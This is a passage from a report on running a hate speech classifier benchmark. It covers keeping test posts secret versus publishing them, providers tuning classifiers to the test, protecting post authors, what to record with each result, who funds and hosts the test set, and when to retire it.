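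If organisers publish their posts and labels, developers may train on them, deliberately or because they collect text from the whole web. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) lists several benchmarks that avoid this by building new questions from recent web data every week or month. A hate speech benchmark needs human labels, so renewing it costs more. Keeping the posts secret prevents most leaks, but then outsiders cannot find wrong labels or check that the sample is fair.

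Delayed release is a compromise between keeping test posts secret and publishing them. For example, organisers score classifiers on the 2027 posts while keeping those posts secret. Once the 2028 posts are labelled, the organisers start scoring on them and publish the 2027 set with every classifier's answers. Developers can then train on the 2027 posts without having seen the 2028 ones. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the 2027 labels, and the organisers can correct the results.

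The drawback is that a mistake may go uncorrected for a year while people choose classifiers based on it. A few outside reviewers could check a random sample of labels in confidence before the first scores appear, which would take them some days. Organisers should also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single label. Publishing it takes almost no effort or money, and when the file comes out, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the organisers used the same file.

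Anchor items have to stay secret for longer because later rounds need them, so outsiders cannot check them for several years. Testing online classifiers also puts secrecy at risk, since the provider receives the text of every post. When Hartmann and colleagues scored their datasets with Perspective, they used a setting to request that the text not be stored, but a tester has to trust the provider to respect such a request. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes how the organisers of DataPerf, a set of contests about training data, avoid this problem. Participants submit packaged software, and a server runs it on hidden tests. NIST does much the same for face recognition.

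### How much could providers gain by tuning to the test?

As with face recognition, a provider can enter several versions and keep the highest score. The table shows how much this would raise recall on average, by luck alone, if all the versions were equally good and any two gave different answers on 15% of the hateful posts.

| Hateful posts in the test | Best of 3 versions | Best of 10 versions |
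|---|---|---|
| 40 | +3.7 points | +6.7 points |
| 140 | +2.0 points | +3.6 points |
| 560 | +1.0 point | +1.8 points |

The gain from entering several versions is small on a year's combined sample in a locale with average prevalence, but it could decide the ranking in a locale like Kenya. Limiting each provider to one or two entries per round removes most of this gain, but it also means testing fewer classifiers. New posts also help, because a version that was lucky on last year's posts has no advantage on this year's.

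Training towards a test can have a much larger effect. The Dynabench hate speech models, trained partly on the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, gained 35 points on it but did no better on ordinary Reddit posts. Their developers wanted a better classifier rather than a higher score, so a provider that set out to raise its score might well produce as wide a gap. But Liu and colleagues found only slight signs that a model had memorised the original MMBench questions, so a public test set does not always distort scores much. Neither case measures how much commercial providers tune hate speech classifiers to tests, and the effect of that tuning remains unknown.

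*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends regular updates and rotating hidden subsets. For a hate speech benchmark, these would stop providers from tuning their classifiers to particular posts, but not from tuning them to the organisers' labelling rules. Tuning to those rules makes a classifier better for platforms that use the same rules, but its score will overstate how well it works on platforms with different ones.

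### Protecting authors

Removing the username from a post does little to hide its author, because anyone can search for the exact words. The risk is greater in a small locale, where a few details about a quarrel may identify the people in it. Publishing a hateful post with its label could expose the author to retaliation and the target to the same abuse again.

Hartmann and colleagues admit that their own requirements make this worse. A classifier that considers context needs to know the sender, the target and the earlier conversation, so its test set has to include them too. Publishing annotators' backgrounds also adds a risk for the annotators. The researchers released the texts' record numbers and scores but not the texts themselves, which better protects the people who wrote them, but means the test set can still shrink as described above.

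Paraphrasing the posts would make them harder to search for, but it would also remove the spellings and local slang that the test is meant to cover. For most locales, it is better to publish the scores and give the texts only to researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone or pass the posts on. The drawbacks are that someone has to check the applications and fewer people will look for mistakes in the labels. Delayed release can work under the same agreement, with each old round going only to approved researchers.

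Authors may also ask organisers to delete their posts. If the organisers have kept every classifier's answer to every post, they can recalculate all the old scores without the deleted posts and don't need to rerun any classifier.

### What to store with each result

A score is hard to use later if nobody knows how the testers produced it. A benchmark should store at least the following.

| Stored with each result | What goes wrong without it |
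|---|---|
| Classifier version, or the time of each query if there is none | An update looks like a change in the posts |
| Threshold | Two settings of one classifier look like two different classifiers |
| Test-set version | Scores from before and after a label correction look comparable |
| Labelling rules, with their date | Offensive posts may count as hateful in one round and not in the next |
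| The classifier's answer to each post | Nobody can recalculate a score after a correction or deletion |

Missing details about how tests were run have already caused problems in language-model testing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, which had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Two groups of testers had used different software to run the test.

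*Every Eval Ever* is a shared file format and public database meant to prevent such confusion. Each record describes one test run: who ran it, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the results, including whether a high score is good or bad. A second file can hold the answer to each item. Each run has its own ID, so the database can keep conflicting results for the same model. By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

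When Batzner and colleagues re-ran some tests from HELM, they found from the answers to individual items that the official run and the new one had used different examples on one test. Both runs followed the same recipe, but the software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows. Comparing average scores would not have revealed the difference in examples.

Even in a common format, results will lack any details that testers never recorded. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, averaged over the database's 31 kinds of source. The model's name was always recorded, but the number of test items was recorded only 30% of the time, the service that ran the model 27%, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, 23%. The researchers made few fields compulsory so that the database could include old results. That is sensible for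 a collection of other people's scores, but the organisers of a new benchmark can be stricter and reject any result that lacks a threshold or the date of the labelling rules.

They should also leave out the text of the posts. Records in *Every Eval Ever* cannot change once the maintainers have accepted them, and errors lead to a separate correction or retraction. This rule helps compare results over time, but it would conflict with an author's request to delete a post.

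Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert results from three common testing tools, including HELM's. Organisers who use their own software would have to write a converter, probably a few days' work, and then keep it up to date.

### Who keeps the test set?

When Jigsaw lost interest in Perspective, no other organisation took it over. Dynabench, by contrast, began inside Facebook (now Meta) and moved to MLCommons in 2022. MLCommons reported at the time that the site had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. It later combined Dynabench with DataPerf under a single working group.

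The transfer saved the software and the data, but it is unclear whether anyone still collects new rounds on Dynabench. In July 2025, the working group promised three new tasks a year on its page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, and still listed finding a "sustainable funding model" among its objectives. BabyLM, a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, once took all its entries through Dynabench, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). It has apparently moved, since its 2026 leaderboard is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A new owner also does not automatically bring more annotators, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that Dynabench's reach was limited by how much labelling people could do, as well as by its central infrastructure.

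Meta treated Papers with Code differently. The site tracked the best results on thousands of benchmarks until Meta shut it down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that users had no warning and that 9,327 leaderboards went offline. Codesota wants to be the site's successor, so it has a reason to stress the loss. Test sets stored with an outside host can also be lost. One such host, data.world, closed its open data community on 13 July 2026 and is deleting the members' data.

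This problem is worst for small languages. Suppose a two-year grant pays for a Twi test set of 20,000 short posts a round. Storing a few megabytes of text costs almost nothing, and the organisers can deposit copies with two institutions on the first day, such as a Ghanaian university library and an archive abroad. The main expense is renewing the test set. If one annotator reads everything and two others check the 3% that might be hateful, a round needs about 21,000 labels. At 200 labels an hour, that is about 106 hours of reading, plus recruitment, training and someone to run it all. The sum is modest, but it is needed every year, and most grants pay for new projects.

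Hartmann and colleagues see no lasting funding model for such work. They want three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own money. The group could also take over tools that companies abandon. Another option is a consortium like MLCommons, which started with more than 50 founding partners and can probably survive the loss of one. But companies have little commercial reason to pay for tests in Twi, and those that do pay may want to influence how their own classifiers are tested. The most realistic arrangement may be for an international body to maintain the software and records for many languages, while a university or language institute in each locale recruits the annotators. The local partner would then need to raise money only for the labelling, and if it missed a year, the old rounds would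 still be available.

### When to stop

Test sets also need repairs between rounds. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) uses the term "benchmark maintenance debt" for the backlog of faulty items that maintainers have to fix or remove before a test is valid again. In a hate speech benchmark, this backlog would consist of items with disputed labels and anchors whose words have changed meaning. If the backlog grows faster than the annotators can clear it, the organisers should stop publishing new scores until the annotators catch up.

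*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* suggests judging a benchmark by whether it can still distinguish between models. That is a good reason to replace adversarial items that every classifier now gets right, but not to drop a random sample of local posts. If ten classifiers all catch 90% of the hateful posts in Kenya, the test no longer helps anyone choose between them, but a moderator still benefits from knowing the figure and whether it drops next year. Replacing a benchmark also takes a lot of work, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says includes collecting new items, persuading people to adopt them and agreeing on a new standard.

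The people who decide whether to retire a test should not gain from the decision. Providers at the top of the ranking have a reason to keep an old test, those at the bottom have a reason to call it outdated, and organisers may keep it because their funding depends on it. It would be better to give the vote to a small panel of local annotators, people from the groups that the hate targets, and moderators who use the results. It would also help to write down in the first round what would end the series. The conditions might include two missed rounds, no access to a random sample of posts, or too few annotators from the locale.

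Earlier closures offer some guidance on how to end a benchmark. In 2020, the maintainers of DAWNBench, a test of how fast computers train AI models, announced a closing date, accepted entries until then and directed people to a successor, MLPerf (Stanford DAWN, *Ending Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench*). Ai2, an American research institute, stopped taking entries for its leaderboards in 2025 but planned to keep the past results on display. The organisers of a hate speech benchmark would also need to let approved researchers check the labels behind the final scores. They can release the last secret posts and anchors to those researchers, since these no longer have to be kept for future rounds.
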